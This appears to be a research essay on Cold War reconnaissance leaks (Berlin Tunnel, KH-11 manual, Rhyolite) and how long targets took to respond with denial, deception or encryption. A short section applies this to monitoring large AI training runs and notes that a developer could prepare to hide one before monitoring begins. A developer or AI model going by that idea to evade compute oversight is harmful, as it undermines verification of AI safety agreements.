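# Leaked Reconnaissance Methods and the Speed of Countermeasures

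## What a leak reveals, and how the speed of a response is measured

States watch one another with cameras in orbit, taps on cables, radio receivers and software that breaks into computers. Each is a collection method, a technical way of gathering information that the party under observation (the watched party) does not volunteer. Sometimes the watched party learns how a method works because a spy sells the manual, a newspaper prints the story, or a diplomat reveals what a camera can do by producing a photograph to win an argument. Such an event is a compromise. Afterwards the watched party may encrypt its messages, move its equipment, stop transmitting or stage a deception. Any such change that reduces or corrupts the information the method yields is a countermeasure.

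Leaks damage some military capabilities more than others. As Green and Long (2017) point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, a new tank still works after the enemy has read about it. Some other capabilities may stop working altogether once the enemy knows of them. Collection methods fall between these extremes, and where a given method falls depends partly on how much the leak revealed.

### Existence, capability and target

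A watched party can learn that a method exists, what it can do, or which target its users have chosen. It can easily learn one of these without the others.

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had known for years that American satellites photographed its territory, but it seems to have been much less sure how much detail the photographs showed. Perry (1977), in *Breakout Warning*, a secret RAND Corporation study for the US arms control agency, thought that Soviet officials might have underestimated the satellites throughout the arms negotiations of 1968 to 1972. The sharpest Soviet pictures of the mid-1970s probably showed objects down to about 90 centimetres across, and Perry reasoned that Soviet designers hiding a weapon might make its installations undetectable at any coarser resolution. His RAND colleague Harris, in *Breakout*, a draft of 1976, put the best American resolution at about half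 a foot, or 15 centimetres. Concealment designed for a 90-centimetre camera may fail against a 15-centimetre one, and anyone who learns the true figure knows how much more they have to hide. A leak about a radio receiver can similarly reveal which frequencies it picks up, and a leak about almost any method can reveal how much ground it covers and how often.

A leak can also reveal the target of surveillance, even when the method is well known. Every army that uses radio knows that others may be listening. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a civilian airliner, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the United States made public its intercepts of Soviet air-defence voice traffic. Green and Long call that interception capability useful but hardly unique. Soviet commanders learned from the disclosure that these particular conversations had been intercepted.

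A state can also advertise what a system does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends showing enough of a weapon to impress the audience while withholding the technical data. American handling of stealth aircraft in the 1980s may be an example. According to Green and Long, the Soviet Union learned that stealth worked but received misleading information about the technology, and a CIA assessment of 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. This account relies on the recollections of one of the deception's architects, and the CIA may have missed a Soviet effort that was in progress. Still, the case suggests that knowing what a method does may not be enough to defeat it.

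Knowledge from separate sources also adds up. *Foreign Knowledge of US Intelligence and Its D&D Implications* (1998), National Intelligence Council testimony to a congressional committee, describes spies, press disclosures and declassified documents as parts of a mosaic whose effect is cumulative. For instance, the material that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed to Moscow amplified what several earlier spies had supplied. In such a case, it is hard to tell which disclosure compromised a method.

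### Denial and deception

Countermeasures are either denial, which keeps the watcher from seeing something, or deception, which shows the watcher something false. The formal definitions in Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, are a little broader. Denial covers any activity that impairs or neutralises collection, and deception includes giving the watcher true information selected to mislead.

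Covering equipment with a tarpaulin is a form of denial. In the 1970s the United States flew two types of photographic satellite over the Soviet Union, HEXAGON for broad surveys and GAMBIT for close detail, in orbits that ground trackers could tell apart. Perry reported that from 1975 Soviet crews left some items in the open when HEXAGON passed and covered or removed them when GAMBIT was overhead. The Americans had swapped the orbits twice by late 1976. The first swap apparently fooled the trackers, and GAMBIT photographed equipment that had previously been out of sight.

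The Soviet Union used deception to hide the underground command posts it built near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, as wartime refuges for its leaders. On the surface they looked like research and development facilities. Bruce recounts that American analysts had the pictures all along but misread them until the early 1980s, when a US Air Force group compared ten years of imagery and found the anomalies.

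The difference matters for timing because a watcher may notice the gap left by a covered launcher or a dead radio channel, while good deception leaves no gap. The pictures keep arriving, and the watcher has no particular reason to go back over them. This is why Harris thought "distorted light, not darkness" was the greater test of an intelligence system.

### Four dates

Four dates describe the course of any case: when the compromise occurs, when the watched party understands what it has learned, when it takes its first countermeasure, and when the watcher notices that something has changed. The response lag is the time from the compromise to the first observed countermeasure. This lag is usually hard to measure, as the Berlin Tunnel, one of the best documented compromises of the Cold War, shows.

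In the early 1950s the Soviet military moved most of its traffic from radio to land lines, and the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, planned a tunnel from West Berlin to tap the cables on the eastern side. On 22 October 1953, according to CIA's *The Berlin Tunnel*, American officers briefed a British audience that included George Blake, a spy for the KGB, the Soviet security service. Blake told his Soviet case officer about the plan in London that December, and a full report went to Moscow on 12 February 1954. The Americans began work on the site the same month. Collection started on 11 May 1955, according to CIA's *Berlin Tunnel* (2024). Meanwhile, a small KGB team searched for the tap and found it by late 1955. On the night of 21–22 April 1956, American lookouts watched a Soviet signals crew dig down to the tap, supposedly by accident.

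The lag was about 28 months counted from Blake's report to his case officer, 26 from Moscow's full report, and just over 11 from the first day of collection. None of these figures measures how fast the KGB could have acted, because it waited on purpose, since closing the tap too soon might have exposed Blake. The KGB also ordered a general tightening of security at some point before the dig, but the CIA gives no date for it. If that order counts as the first countermeasure, the lag might have been a few months or nearly the whole period. The fourth date also has two possible values, because the Americans knew in April 1956 that they had lost the tap but did not learn why until Blake's exposure in 1961.

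The second date is available here, at least approximately, because Blake's case officer, Sergei Kondrashev, later wrote a history of the Berlin intelligence war with two Western co-authors, and the CIA's chronology relies on it. Outsiders usually can't observe when the other side understands what it has learned. They may know that a document went missing in March, but not when a translator reached it, when a superior believed it, or when it got to the people with the authority to move a missile or change a cipher.

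With that date missing, most published lags are upper or lower bounds. Call the four dates *t*₁ to *t*₄. If the countermeasure really was a response to the compromise, the dates fall in order, and

*t*₃ − *t*₂ ≤ *t*₃ − *t*₁ ≤ *t*₄ − *t*₁.

The term on the left is the time the watched party took to act once it understood. The middle term is the response lag. The term on the right is often all that the watcher can calculate, because it knows only the day it noticed the countermeasure, and this term is an upper bound on the other two. Investigators can also underestimate the lag. If they date a compromise from a spy's arrest or a newspaper article, but the watched party had the information earlier, their figure is a lower bound. If no countermeasure has appeared by the end of the record, one can conclude only that the lag lasted at least until then, or that the countermeasure worked and went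 unnoticed.

The fourth date also depends on whether anyone is looking. Harris complained in 1976 that American study of Soviet concealment had been sporadic. In 1973 the national photo-interpretation centre put a single interpreter on the subject, and by late 1976 that person had other duties. Analysts had found more deception where they had looked than where they had not. Harris also quoted Amrom Katz, a veteran of aerial reconnaissance, on the tautology that nobody has ever found what the Soviets successfully hid. Harris concluded that the evidence could support only a lower bound on Soviet countermeasures.

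### Would it have happened anyway?

Even four exact dates would not show that the leak caused the change. The watched party may have already suspected the method, or it may have been changing its habits for unrelated reasons. The effect of a leak is the difference between what the watched party did and what it would have done without the leak. Nobody can observe what it would have done, which is known as the counterfactual problem.

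Between 1969 and 1971 the Soviet Union introduced a nationwide system for concealment from satellites, which Harris calls OMEGA. It controlled radio emissions and warned sites of observation from above. When the first HEXAGON satellite was launched, the Soviets immediately entered its mission and the width of the strip it photographed into OMEGA, and Soviet communications intercepted by the Americans suggested prior knowledge. All this happened before the KH-11 satellite, whose manual a former CIA employee sold to the Soviet Union in 1978. A tarpaulin photographed in 1979 might partly reflect what the Soviets learned from that manual, or it might equally be routine under a system then about ten years old.

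It is hard to infer what a country knows from how it behaves. Perry observed that Soviet concealment increased after 1968 and spread further after 1972, and took this as a sign that Soviet officials had come to appreciate how good the satellites were. That may be right, but the first strategic arms agreements, also from 1972, restricted new concealment and left existing practices alone, which gave the Soviet Union a legal motive to establish its practices early. Perry's inference also can't be used to measure the speed of the Soviet response. If the increase in concealment is the evidence for when the Soviets understood, the interval between understanding and concealment will always appear to be zero.

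The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, met the same difficulty when it listed harmful press disclosures for a committee after the attacks of September 2001. One entry in The Intercept's *Pages From Denial and Deception Except Redacted* (2017), an extract from that list, concerns a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* about Israel's attack on the American ship *Liberty* in 1967. The NSA saw no change in the target as a result of the letter. The target did plan to upgrade to fibre and cable, but the agency could not confirm whether the letter was a factor. Many organisations were laying fibre in 2000, so the target may have upgraded anyway. The NSA also told the committee that it had left out some confirmed disclosures, including some after which the target did not change. That is reasonable in a list of damage, but a reader who used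 the list to estimate how often leaks lead to countermeasures would overestimate. Official inquiries into a compromise, known as damage assessments, face both problems.

### What might lengthen or shorten the lag

How quickly a state responds to a leak may depend on the cost and difficulty of the countermeasure. Green and Long describe an alleged American programme of the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, for disrupting Soviet military command. They argue that Washington kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. The airliner intercepts were different because new procedures and encryption would have been expensive, and the Soviet Air Defence Forces were a slow and powerful bureaucracy likely to resist them. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* finds more generally that states are readier to reveal a secret capability when they doubt the adversary's ability to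 respond. However, this is evidence of what American officials expected, and they could have been wrong.

Some countermeasures also take a long time to build, whatever the budget. A commander can order radio silence in an afternoon, but other responses require new equipment. In the 1960s the United States was tracking Soviet missile submarines very successfully. After a spy ring revealed this, the Soviets needed quieter submarines, which shipyards had to design and build. Green and Long add that the United States took years to regain part of the lost ability. That recovery time is easy to confuse with the time the Soviets took to respond.

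The watched party may also doubt what it hears, since intelligence services distrust secrets that are offered to them. In 1976, American counterintelligence officials were still arguing, after more than a decade, over whether certain Soviet defectors were genuine, and Soviet officers had good reason to be as wary of an American who walked in with a manual. Such doubt delays the second date, and the watcher will probably mistake it for slowness in acting.

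The watched party may also respond slowly when it believes a source, because acting on the information could expose that source. To protect Blake, the KGB told neither Soviet military intelligence nor the East German security service about the tunnel, so the lines kept carrying real business. The Americans and British recorded about 40,000 hours of telephone conversations.

Finally, the watched party may leave the method running and feed it false information. The KGB had nearly a year to do this in Berlin. After Blake's arrest, American officials examined the possibility closely and decided that the intelligence was genuine, though the CIA concedes that nobody can be certain while the KGB's archives remain closed. Perhaps the need to keep Blake's role secret also ruled out deception, since faking convincing military traffic would have required telling more people. A watched party that does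 choose deception will avoid any visible change, so to outsiders the leak will appear to have done no harm.

### Watching AI compute

The same questions arise for artificial intelligence. AI compute means the specialised chips on which developers build and run AI models, together with the data centres that house them. Training is the process of building a model, in which the chips process vast quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. For the largest models, this can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Governments and researchers want to monitor large training runs because these produce the most capable systems, including ones that might help an attacker break into computers or design a weapon. Such runs also need so much hardware and electricity that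 an outsider has some chance of detecting them. If states ever agree to limit these runs, each will want evidence that the others are complying, as Washington and Moscow did with missiles. Researchers have published most of the proposed monitoring methods before anyone has used them, so a developer who means to hide a training run can begin on countermeasures before monitoring starts.

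## The KH-11 satellite manual sold in 1978

In early 1978 a former CIA clerk sold a Soviet intelligence officer the manual for the KH-11, then the newest American photographic satellite. Court records date the sale to within about a week. The Soviet response is much harder to date, because American officials have described it only in general terms.

### Pictures without film

Earlier American satellites took photographs on film and dropped the film to earth. Air Force planes caught the packets in midair as they parachuted down (Wilson 1978, *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual*, *Washington Post*). HEXAGON and GAMBIT returned a capsule every one to six weeks (Perry, in the second part of Harris's *Breakout* draft), so a crisis could be over before anyone saw the pictures.

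The Space Review traces the KH-11 to 1963, when Albert Wheelon, the CIA official in charge of new collection technology, was watching football on television and realized that satellites could relay intelligence pictures too. The idea led to an order for his colleague Leslie Dirks to build a system that delivered images almost immediately.

A Titan 3D rocket put the first KH-11 into a polar orbit on 19 December 1976. The satellite recorded its images electronically and radioed them to the ground through relay satellites. Film satellites lasted three to six months, and Perry estimated that none was working over the Soviet Union for 60 to 90 days a year. The KH-11 had no film to run out, so it could stay up much longer. But it lacked GAMBIT's sharpness and HEXAGON's breadth of coverage, so Perry didn't expect it to be better in every way.

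### Hiding from a satellite on a known orbit

A satellite's path is easy to predict because gravity largely determines it. Once trackers have measured the orbit, they can calculate where the satellite will be for days ahead. In a low polar orbit, it circles the earth in about an hour and a half. The earth turns beneath it, so each track crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometres west of the last. If the trackers can estimate the width of the strip the camera covers, they can list the minutes when a given base will be in view. The base's crew keeps the silo doors closed or the launcher in a shed until the satellite has passed. If the satellite fires its engines and changes orbit, the trackers must measure it again and issue a new list.

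Both superpowers timed secret work to avoid the other's satellites. According to a book Wilson cites, the crew of the *Glomar Explorer*, the ship the CIA sent to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, waited until Soviet satellites had passed out of range before lowering a steel cable through the ship's hull.

A base cannot stop work for every object that passes overhead, so hiding from satellites depends on knowing which ones carry cameras. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's history of the case (DIA, 2019), the Soviets knew the KH-11 flew over their territory but had classified it as non-photographic. Wilson's sources told him that the Soviets therefore made no attempt to hide from it for more than a year.

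Nobody has published the Soviet reasoning. The KH-11 dropped no capsules, and it transmitted upwards, which probably left Soviet receivers on the ground with less to pick up. It also stayed at least 165 miles above the earth, while HEXAGON usually came down to a little over 100, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. Soviet designers had nothing like it, and Perry thought they might be ten years behind in building anything so complex. The mistake is still surprising, given how quickly the Soviets had identified HEXAGON's mission. Anthony Kenden, a Western space expert writing in early 1978, correctly identified the KH-11's kind of mission, although he mistook the satellite for a HEXAGON in an unusually high orbit.

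### *Aviation Week* holds the story

The fullest account of how Washington knew about the mistake comes from the journalist Craig Covault, in an article that the website AmericaSpace republished. He recalls that by early 1977 he and his colleague Philip Klass had worked out what the new satellite was from its orbit, the size of the rocket, and tips from engineers and military officers. Covault took the story to General David Jones, then acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who confirmed it and asked the magazine to delay publishing it.

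Jones told him that the United States had intercepted discussions in which the Soviets judged that the satellite was probably an advanced weather satellite. They were leaving silo doors open and new aircraft uncovered during its passes, and the Americans were seeing details of the warheads for the first time. *Aviation Week* held the story until 28 August 1978, and in return Covault received secret briefings on the Soviet space programme.

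This account is one man's recollection, written decades later, and it dates the sale of the manual to the summer of 1978 instead of the winter. Jones also had a reason to make the secret sound valuable. U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings (1980) observed that nobody outside the American and Soviet intelligence services could judge whether the misclassification had happened. Even if it had, Soviet analysts might soon have corrected their mistake without the manual, since two reporters with a pocket calculator had identified the satellite within months.

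### The sale in Athens

William Kampiles joined the CIA in March 1977 as a junior watch officer, relaying incoming reports at its headquarters in Langley, Virginia. He wanted to become an operations officer, but the agency turned him down, and he resigned that November. He took with him Copy 155 of the *KH-11 System Technical Manual*, which the watch office kept in a file near his desk. The Associated Press reported in *CIA Employee Convicted of Espionage* that there were 350 copies.

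*United States v. Kampiles* (Cummings, 1979), the appeal court opinion that upheld the conviction, reports that Kampiles flew to Athens on 19 February 1978. On 23 February he gave the cover, table of contents and first section to Michael Zavali, a Soviet military attaché and intelligence officer, and on 2 March he delivered the other seven sections. Zavali paid him $3,000, and they arranged to meet again in August.

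Kampiles seems to have hoped that the CIA would now hire him as a double agent. In May he contacted George Joannides, a more senior CIA employee, then sent him a letter describing the meetings but not the manual. Joannides passed the letter on only in late July, according to a chronology by a former CIA officer on the careers website ClearanceJobs. Officials from the CIA and the FBI interviewed Kampiles on 14 August, he confessed the next day, and federal agents arrested him on 17 August. At his trial in November he denied stealing the manual (Zimmer, 1978, *Accused Spy Denies Stealing Secrets*). The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, of which he served about 18.

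*CIA Official Testifies at Spy Trial* (Zimmer, 1978) reports that Dirks, by then the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, testified about the manual the Soviets had bought. He said the CIA had prepared it under his direction in 1976 for people who used the photographs. It set out exactly how the system worked and what it could and could not do, so a Soviet reader would have learned that the satellite carried a camera and how well the camera performed. The limitations were perhaps the most useful part for anyone with equipment to hide. The jury saw a censored copy, which the judge refused to release to reporters.

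### Signs of a response

The DIA reports that in 1978 its analysts noticed a sizeable increase in Soviet efforts to avoid detection from space, even for types of weapon that satellites had already photographed. The KH-11 collected less information on troop and equipment deployments, the SS-20 mobile intermediate-range missile, and the Backfire bomber. In November 1978 Wilson's sources said much the same, adding that the Soviets were moving some weapons out of the camera's range when the satellite passed over certain points. Many specialists blamed the manual, though officials told him they could not be sure it was the only reason.

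No one has published monthly figures for how often the KH-11 passed over SS-20 and Backfire bases in clear weather, and how often it found equipment in the open. The weather matters because cloud covers 60 per cent of the Soviet Union on average, by Perry's figure, and a cloudy spring could look like concealment. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, drafted a history with a heading for adversary reactions to each system (NRO 1995). The released text has almost nothing under those headings for photographic satellites. The draft also contains a reminder to compile a timeline matching disclosures, including Kampiles's, to other events.

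Without such figures, other explanations are hard to rule out. Soviet concealment had been growing for years before the sale. Kampiles's lawyer said he had been told that 17 copies of the manual were missing, so the Soviets might have had another source. From August, the arrest and the *Aviation Week* article also publicized the satellite, so anything the Soviets did that autumn may have been partly a response to the publicity.

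### Photographs or a letter?

The DIA gives its own analysts much of the credit for catching Kampiles. It says they saw the Soviets hiding and warned counterintelligence officers, the CIA opened an investigation, and DIA analysts then supplied evidence for the trial. According to Cummings, however, Kampiles's own letter brought him to Washington, and his confession was central to the prosecution's case. The supporting evidence Cummings describes is mainly travel and bank records, the missing copy of the manual, and testimony about how Soviet intelligence recruits people. The DIA also makes errors. It says the manual left the national photo-interpretation centre, but the court placed it in the CIA watch office, and it says Kampiles helped prepare a document that dates from the year before he joined.

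Both versions could be partly right. Marro (1978), in *Soviets Allegedly Got Spy Satellite Manuel*, a *Washington Star* article published days after the arrest, cited an intelligence source who said that the FBI already had some sign of a leak when the letter arrived. The FBI did not know where the information had come from, and the CIA noticed that the manual was missing only after the FBI had questioned Kampiles. Cummings also refers to an investigation of the KH-11 breach that was already under way by the August interviews. Investigators may have learned of the leak from the photographs and then identified the person responsible from the letter.

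However, Marro does not say what the FBI's sign was, and his story would fit an informant in Moscow as well as a drop in imagery. His sources also seem to have confused the KH-11 with HEXAGON. Hindsight may have shaped what analysts saw if they noticed the hiding only after the confession, but it could not have done so if they noticed it before they knew about the manual.

### How long the Soviets took

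The Soviets had the whole manual on 2 March 1978. If the FBI's early sign was the drop in imagery, American analysts had noticed a countermeasure by 14 August at the latest, so the response lag was at most five and a half months. If the sign was something else, the earliest dated report of Soviet hiding is Wilson's article of 23 November, and the upper bound rises to nearly nine months. There is no good lower bound, because the DIA dates the change only to 1978, and a decline that began in January would have come before the sale. A lag of one to five months seems most likely, but this is a judgement.

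Such a short lag is plausible because the countermeasure took little effort. The Soviets already used the OMEGA system to warn bases about other satellites and only had to add one more. A base commander needed to know when the satellite would pass, but not that the manual existed. At a White House meeting after the arrest, Admiral Dan Murphy of the National Security Council staff argued to Covault that the manual might not have circulated widely in the Soviet military. He may have been right, but the countermeasure probably didn't require wide circulation.

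The Soviets may have had two reasons to delay countermeasures. They may have suspected that the manual was an American plant, although according to *Proceedings* they could probably check by observing the satellite with their large ground-based optical and electronic systems. They also expected Kampiles back in August, which gave them a reason to protect him, as the KGB had protected Blake in Berlin. If the DIA is right, they improved their concealment anyway, perhaps because they reckoned that this would not lead investigators to one reader of a manual with 350 copies.

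### What American analysts had expected

The US government released the *Breakout* draft in June 2025, but Harris and Perry wrote it in 1976, before the first KH-11 flew. It is therefore a forecast and contains no evidence about the manual. Harris expected that concealment alone would probably weaken American warning of Soviet strategic moves in the late 1970s. He noted that by 1974 the Soviets were coordinating their concealment, shielding missile transport at one place and signs of submarine construction at another over similar periods. Perry thought they might do sensitive work at night, under seasonal cloud or inside ordinary-looking factory buildings.

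The draft also considers what might happen if the Soviets learned how sharp American pictures really were. They had always distinguished permitted observation from espionage, and might decide that such detailed pictures were espionage and act against the satellites with jamming, lasers or other weapons. Perry worried that losing three KH-11s in a row would leave a gap of six months to a year, during which the Soviets could deploy new missiles unseen. The accounts of 1978 describe only concealment, which fits another of Harris's arguments, that short of war a state has little reason to risk attacking satellites when hiding from them is enough.

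### What the KH-11 could still see

American officials disagreed about how much they had lost. Intelligence professionals called the loss a disaster, according to Wilson, while officials in the Carter administration thought it serious but believed they could still monitor arms control agreements. They argued that nobody can move a missile silo, or a submarine in its berth or under construction, when a satellite comes over. Closing a silo door hides the warhead, but analysts can still count the silo.

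The administration stood to benefit from this view because it hoped to get a new arms treaty through the Senate. The physical point is still true, but it applies to only part of what the KH-11 had been photographing. The strategic arms agreements limited fixed silos and submarines and restricted their concealment. The SS-20, a mobile missile, was outside those limits. Harris had complained in 1976 that the agreements protected what was easy to see, which was often less important than what they left out.

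The United States launched more KH-11s after the sale, probably in part because crews hiding from one had to interrupt their work for its passes all year round. The satellite's quick delivery of images was also still useful in a crisis, and the manual did not help countries that could not track satellites. No substitute was readily available, since the KH-11 had taken nearly seven years to develop and the Air Force and CIA were expected to phase out the film satellites as it took over.

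On 1 October 1978 President Jimmy Carter acknowledged for the first time that the United States photographed other countries from space, according to Richelson's *Lifting the Veil*. *Proceedings* described the speech as preparation for the Senate debate, in which the administration might have to produce satellite photographs to show that it could check Soviet compliance.

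## Betrayed signals satellites and the encryption of Soviet missile telemetry

Between April 1975 and December 1976, two young Californians sold Soviet intelligence officers documents about American satellites that carried radio receivers instead of cameras. The receivers picked up telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. By 1978 Soviet engineers were encrypting some of the telemetry that American arms negotiators most wanted to keep readable. The timing makes it harder to blame the sale. Johnson (1998), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal NSA history, dates the first intercepted evidence of a Soviet ability to encrypt telemetry to 1974, the year before the sale began.

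### How analysts read a test flight

A missile that fails in flight leaves little to examine, so its designers fit it with sensors. *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story* (Bernard, 2004) lists sensors for tank and combustion pressure, turbine speed, valve position, fuel flow, acceleration, vibration and temperature. Onboard equipment combines the readings into a radio signal. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979), an *Aviation Week* article, reports that a test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) produced about 50 channels, or separate series of readings.

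An eavesdropper receives these channels without labels or units. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) explains that analysts had to recognise a signal as telemetry, match it to a particular test, and decide which channel carried which measurement. The shape of a trace helps identify the measurement. A switch produces a sudden step, while a discharging battery produces a slow slope. An accelerometer's readings climb as the engine burns fuel and the missile gets lighter, then drop to zero when the engine stops. Analysts also had to work out the scale of each channel, partly by comparing it with radar tracking of the same flight.

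The missile's weight then follows from Newton's second law. Suppose an upper stage burns with constant thrust above most of the atmosphere. Its accelerometer reads *a*₁ at one moment and *a*₂ later, after the engine has burned a mass Δ*m* of fuel. Thrust equals mass times acceleration at both moments, so *m*₁*a*₁ = (*m*₁ − Δ*m*)*a*₂, and

*m*₁ = Δ*m* × *a*₂ / (*a*₂ − *a*₁).

If the stage burns 6,000 kilograms while the reading rises from 10 to 12.5 metres per second squared, the missile weighed 30,000 kilograms at the start. The same method gives the mass that remains when the fuel runs out. Subtracting the mass of the empty stage leaves the throw weight, the weight of the warheads plus the equipment that carries and releases them. Both calculations need Δ*m*, which comes from the fuel-flow channel. An American official told Robinson that without that channel it would be hard to calculate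 a missile's range, throw weight or launch weight.

To find a missile's range, analysts add up its acceleration over the whole burn and correct for gravity, which gives its speed when the engine stops. The speed, height and direction at that moment determine where the warhead lands. Soviet crews aimed many ICBM tests at the Kamchatka peninsula, which was short of the missiles' full range. Analysts therefore had to use the speed, weight and unused fuel to estimate how much farther a missile could have flown.

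Accuracy depends heavily on the guidance system, which measures the missile's motion and shuts off the engine at a calculated speed. An error of one metre per second in that speed can move an ICBM's landing point by several kilometres. The guidance channels help analysts estimate such errors. Robinson's official was less worried about losing those channels because, he said, the United States had another, secret way of measuring accuracy.

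Robinson reported that the Soviets encrypted telemetry with a one-time code. Such a code combines each reading with a random number that the sender never uses again, so nobody without the list of numbers can recover the reading. An eavesdropper can still detect the transmission and use the shift in its frequency to work out how fast the missile is approaching or receding, but cannot read the fuel flow or tank pressures.

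### Listening from 22,000 miles

The United States had intercepted Soviet telemetry since the 1950s from ground stations, aircraft and ships. The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether* describes two CIA stations in northern Iran, one of them much closer than other American stations to Tyuratam, the main Soviet launch site. The curve of the earth hides a missile from a distant receiver until it has climbed above the horizon. For a receiver at sea level 1,000 kilometres away, the missile must climb about 80 kilometres, by which time its first stage may have finished burning. A mountaintop station can receive the signal sooner, but only while the host country allows it to operate. Turkey suspended American operations for three years from 1975, and the CIA lost its Iranian stations in the revolution of 1979.

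The Rhyolite satellites avoided both problems. They sat about 22,000 miles above Asia, according to the *New York Times* article *Soviet Spies Got Data on Satellites Intended for Monitoring Arms Pact* (Lindsey, 1979). At that height a satellite takes a day to circle the earth, so it keeps pace with the ground below and always has the launch site in view. But a signal that travels 36 times as far arrives about 1,300 times weaker, so the satellite needs large, sensitive antennas.

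*The PONY EXPRESS*, Borgerson's memoir of his service as a US Navy officer in the early 1970s, dates the first two launches to 1970 and 1973. Borgerson recalls that the satellites collected telemetry well during launch and the middle of the flight, but poorly when warheads came down in the North Pacific. Lindsey reported that Rhyolite could cover Pacific landings too. Borgerson's account may be more reliable on this point, since he served on the small warships that collected the missing signals. The ships sailed to the middle of the impact area, and their crews started the tape recorders about ten minutes before the warhead was due.

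### What Boyce and Lee sold

Christopher Boyce was a clerk at TRW Systems, the California company that developed the satellites. He worked in a vault used for coded messages between the plant and CIA headquarters. He and his boyhood friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold documents to the KGB in Mexico and Vienna until shortly before their arrests in January 1977.

At their trials that spring, prosecutors accused them of selling thousands of classified documents but discussed only one, a study of Pyramider. Pyramider was a proposed satellite system for relaying messages from American spies, and the CIA never built it. Two years later Lindsey obtained transcripts of CIA and FBI interviews in which the convicted men described selling technical specifications and operating details of Rhyolite and Argus. Lindsey called Argus another working system for intercepting telemetry. He reported that the National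 Security Council and the Justice Department had concealed these losses at the trials.

Open testimony about Rhyolite would have alerted every other government whose signals the United States was intercepting, including China's. But concealing the program also kept its loss out of the public debate over whether the United States could verify a new arms treaty. It is uncertain what the KGB received, because the published account rests on what the two men told their interrogators. They had given conflicting accounts in court, where Boyce testified that Lee coerced him and Lee said Boyce had told him they were passing false information for the CIA.

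Geoffrey Prime, a British spy for the KGB, might have told Moscow about Rhyolite earlier, but it is unclear whether or when he did. Prime worked as a Russian-language specialist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, from 1968 to 1977 and spied throughout. GCHQ worked closely with the NSA, so he had some chance of learning about American satellites. British police uncovered his spying in 1982 after arresting him for sexual offences, and a judge sentenced him to 38 years in prison.

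### The order of events

Johnson writes that the Soviets only ever encrypted telemetry on some missile programmes. NSA censors removed the name of the missile whose telemetry the Soviets encrypted most heavily. Johnson also reports that in 1978 they began encrypting telemetry from re-entry, when the warhead falls back through the atmosphere. Lindsey gives a different starting date, about six months after the arrests of Boyce and Lee, which would be mid-1977.

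According to Robinson, the Soviets stopped encrypting telemetry after the United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, a body the two governments had set up to discuss compliance with arms agreements. They resumed in December 1978, when they encrypted data from a test of the SS-18, their heaviest ICBM. The main source for the 1980s is a secret 1984 American report on Soviet compliance. In the *Washington Times* article *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts*, Gertz (1985) revealed the report's complaints about encryption on two new ICBMs, the SS-24 and SS-25, and a submarine-launched missile, the SS-N-20. *Violating SALT*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, put the encrypted share of SS-25 test data at more than 90 per cent.

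| Date | Soviet telemetry | Betrayals and diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | | Prime joins GCHQ |
| 1972 | | First arms limitation agreement restricts concealment |
| 1974 | First American evidence of an ability to encrypt | |
| April 1975 | | Boyce and Lee begin selling documents |
| January 1977 | | Police arrest Boyce and Lee |
| Mid-1977 | Encryption begins, according to Lindsey | |
| Before December 1978 | Encryption stops for a time | United States complains |
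| 1978 | Encryption of re-entry data begins | |
| December 1978 | Encryption on an SS-18 test | Foreign ministers discuss a new treaty |
| June 1979 | | The two leaders sign SALT II |
| By 1984 | Encryption on the SS-24, SS-25 and SS-N-20 | United States protests about the SS-25 |

### Did the betrayal cause the encryption?

If the NSA's date of 1974 is right, Boyce and Lee can't have prompted the Soviets to develop telemetry encryption, because they sold nothing until 1975. Johnson had access to NSA files, and Lindsey apparently did not. But Johnson refers to evidence of a capability, which might mean a few trial transmissions. Lindsey's date could mark when encryption became common, or when American officials started talking about it. The 1974 date does not rule out Prime as a source, since he had been at GCHQ for about six years by then.

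The time needed to field the equipment might have helped settle the question, but no published figure is available. Encrypting telemetry takes much more preparation than closing a silo door when a satellite passes. Engineers have to build a unit that fits inside the missile and survives the vibration of launch, and ground stations and tracking ships need matching equipment and the right codes. If this took two years, equipment that appeared in 1974 would have resulted from a decision in 1972, the year of the first arms limitation agreement, and encryption that began in mid-1977 from a decision in mid-1975, just after the first sale. Both events are plausible triggers. If the Soviets already had working equipment in 1974, however, they could probably have extended it to other missiles much faster.

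The Soviets also had good reasons to encrypt their telemetry that did not depend on spies. The concealment rule in the 1972 SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) agreement protected verification by "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own satellites and sensors. The agreement did not define the term, but each side knew that the other intercepted its test signals. Borgerson's ship sailed among the Soviet tracking vessels with its antennas in plain view while Soviet helicopters photographed it. His crew practised on imitation Soviet telemetry, but never near the Soviet ships, because that would have revealed how well the Americans knew the real frequencies and formats. The Soviets therefore knew that the Americans collected their telemetry, but had much less basis for judging how good the collection was.

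Boyce and Lee could have filled that gap. Their documents would have shown that the Americans could record a missile from the start of its flight, far beyond the reach of any ship. The timing that Lindsey reported also makes sense, because a sudden change in Soviet telemetry while the two men were still selling might have led the Americans to look for a leak at TRW. The arrests removed the Soviets' reason to wait, as George Blake's exposure would have done for the KGB in Berlin.

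The re-entry encryption of 1978 fits this explanation less well. If Borgerson is right, Rhyolite was weakest at that stage, and the Americans collected most re-entry telemetry from ships, aircraft and an Alaskan island that the Soviets could observe for themselves. The encryption also followed the diplomacy, stopping after an American complaint and resuming while the foreign ministers were negotiating what the next treaty would allow. It looks at least partly like a test of the limits of a rule that the two sides had not yet settled.

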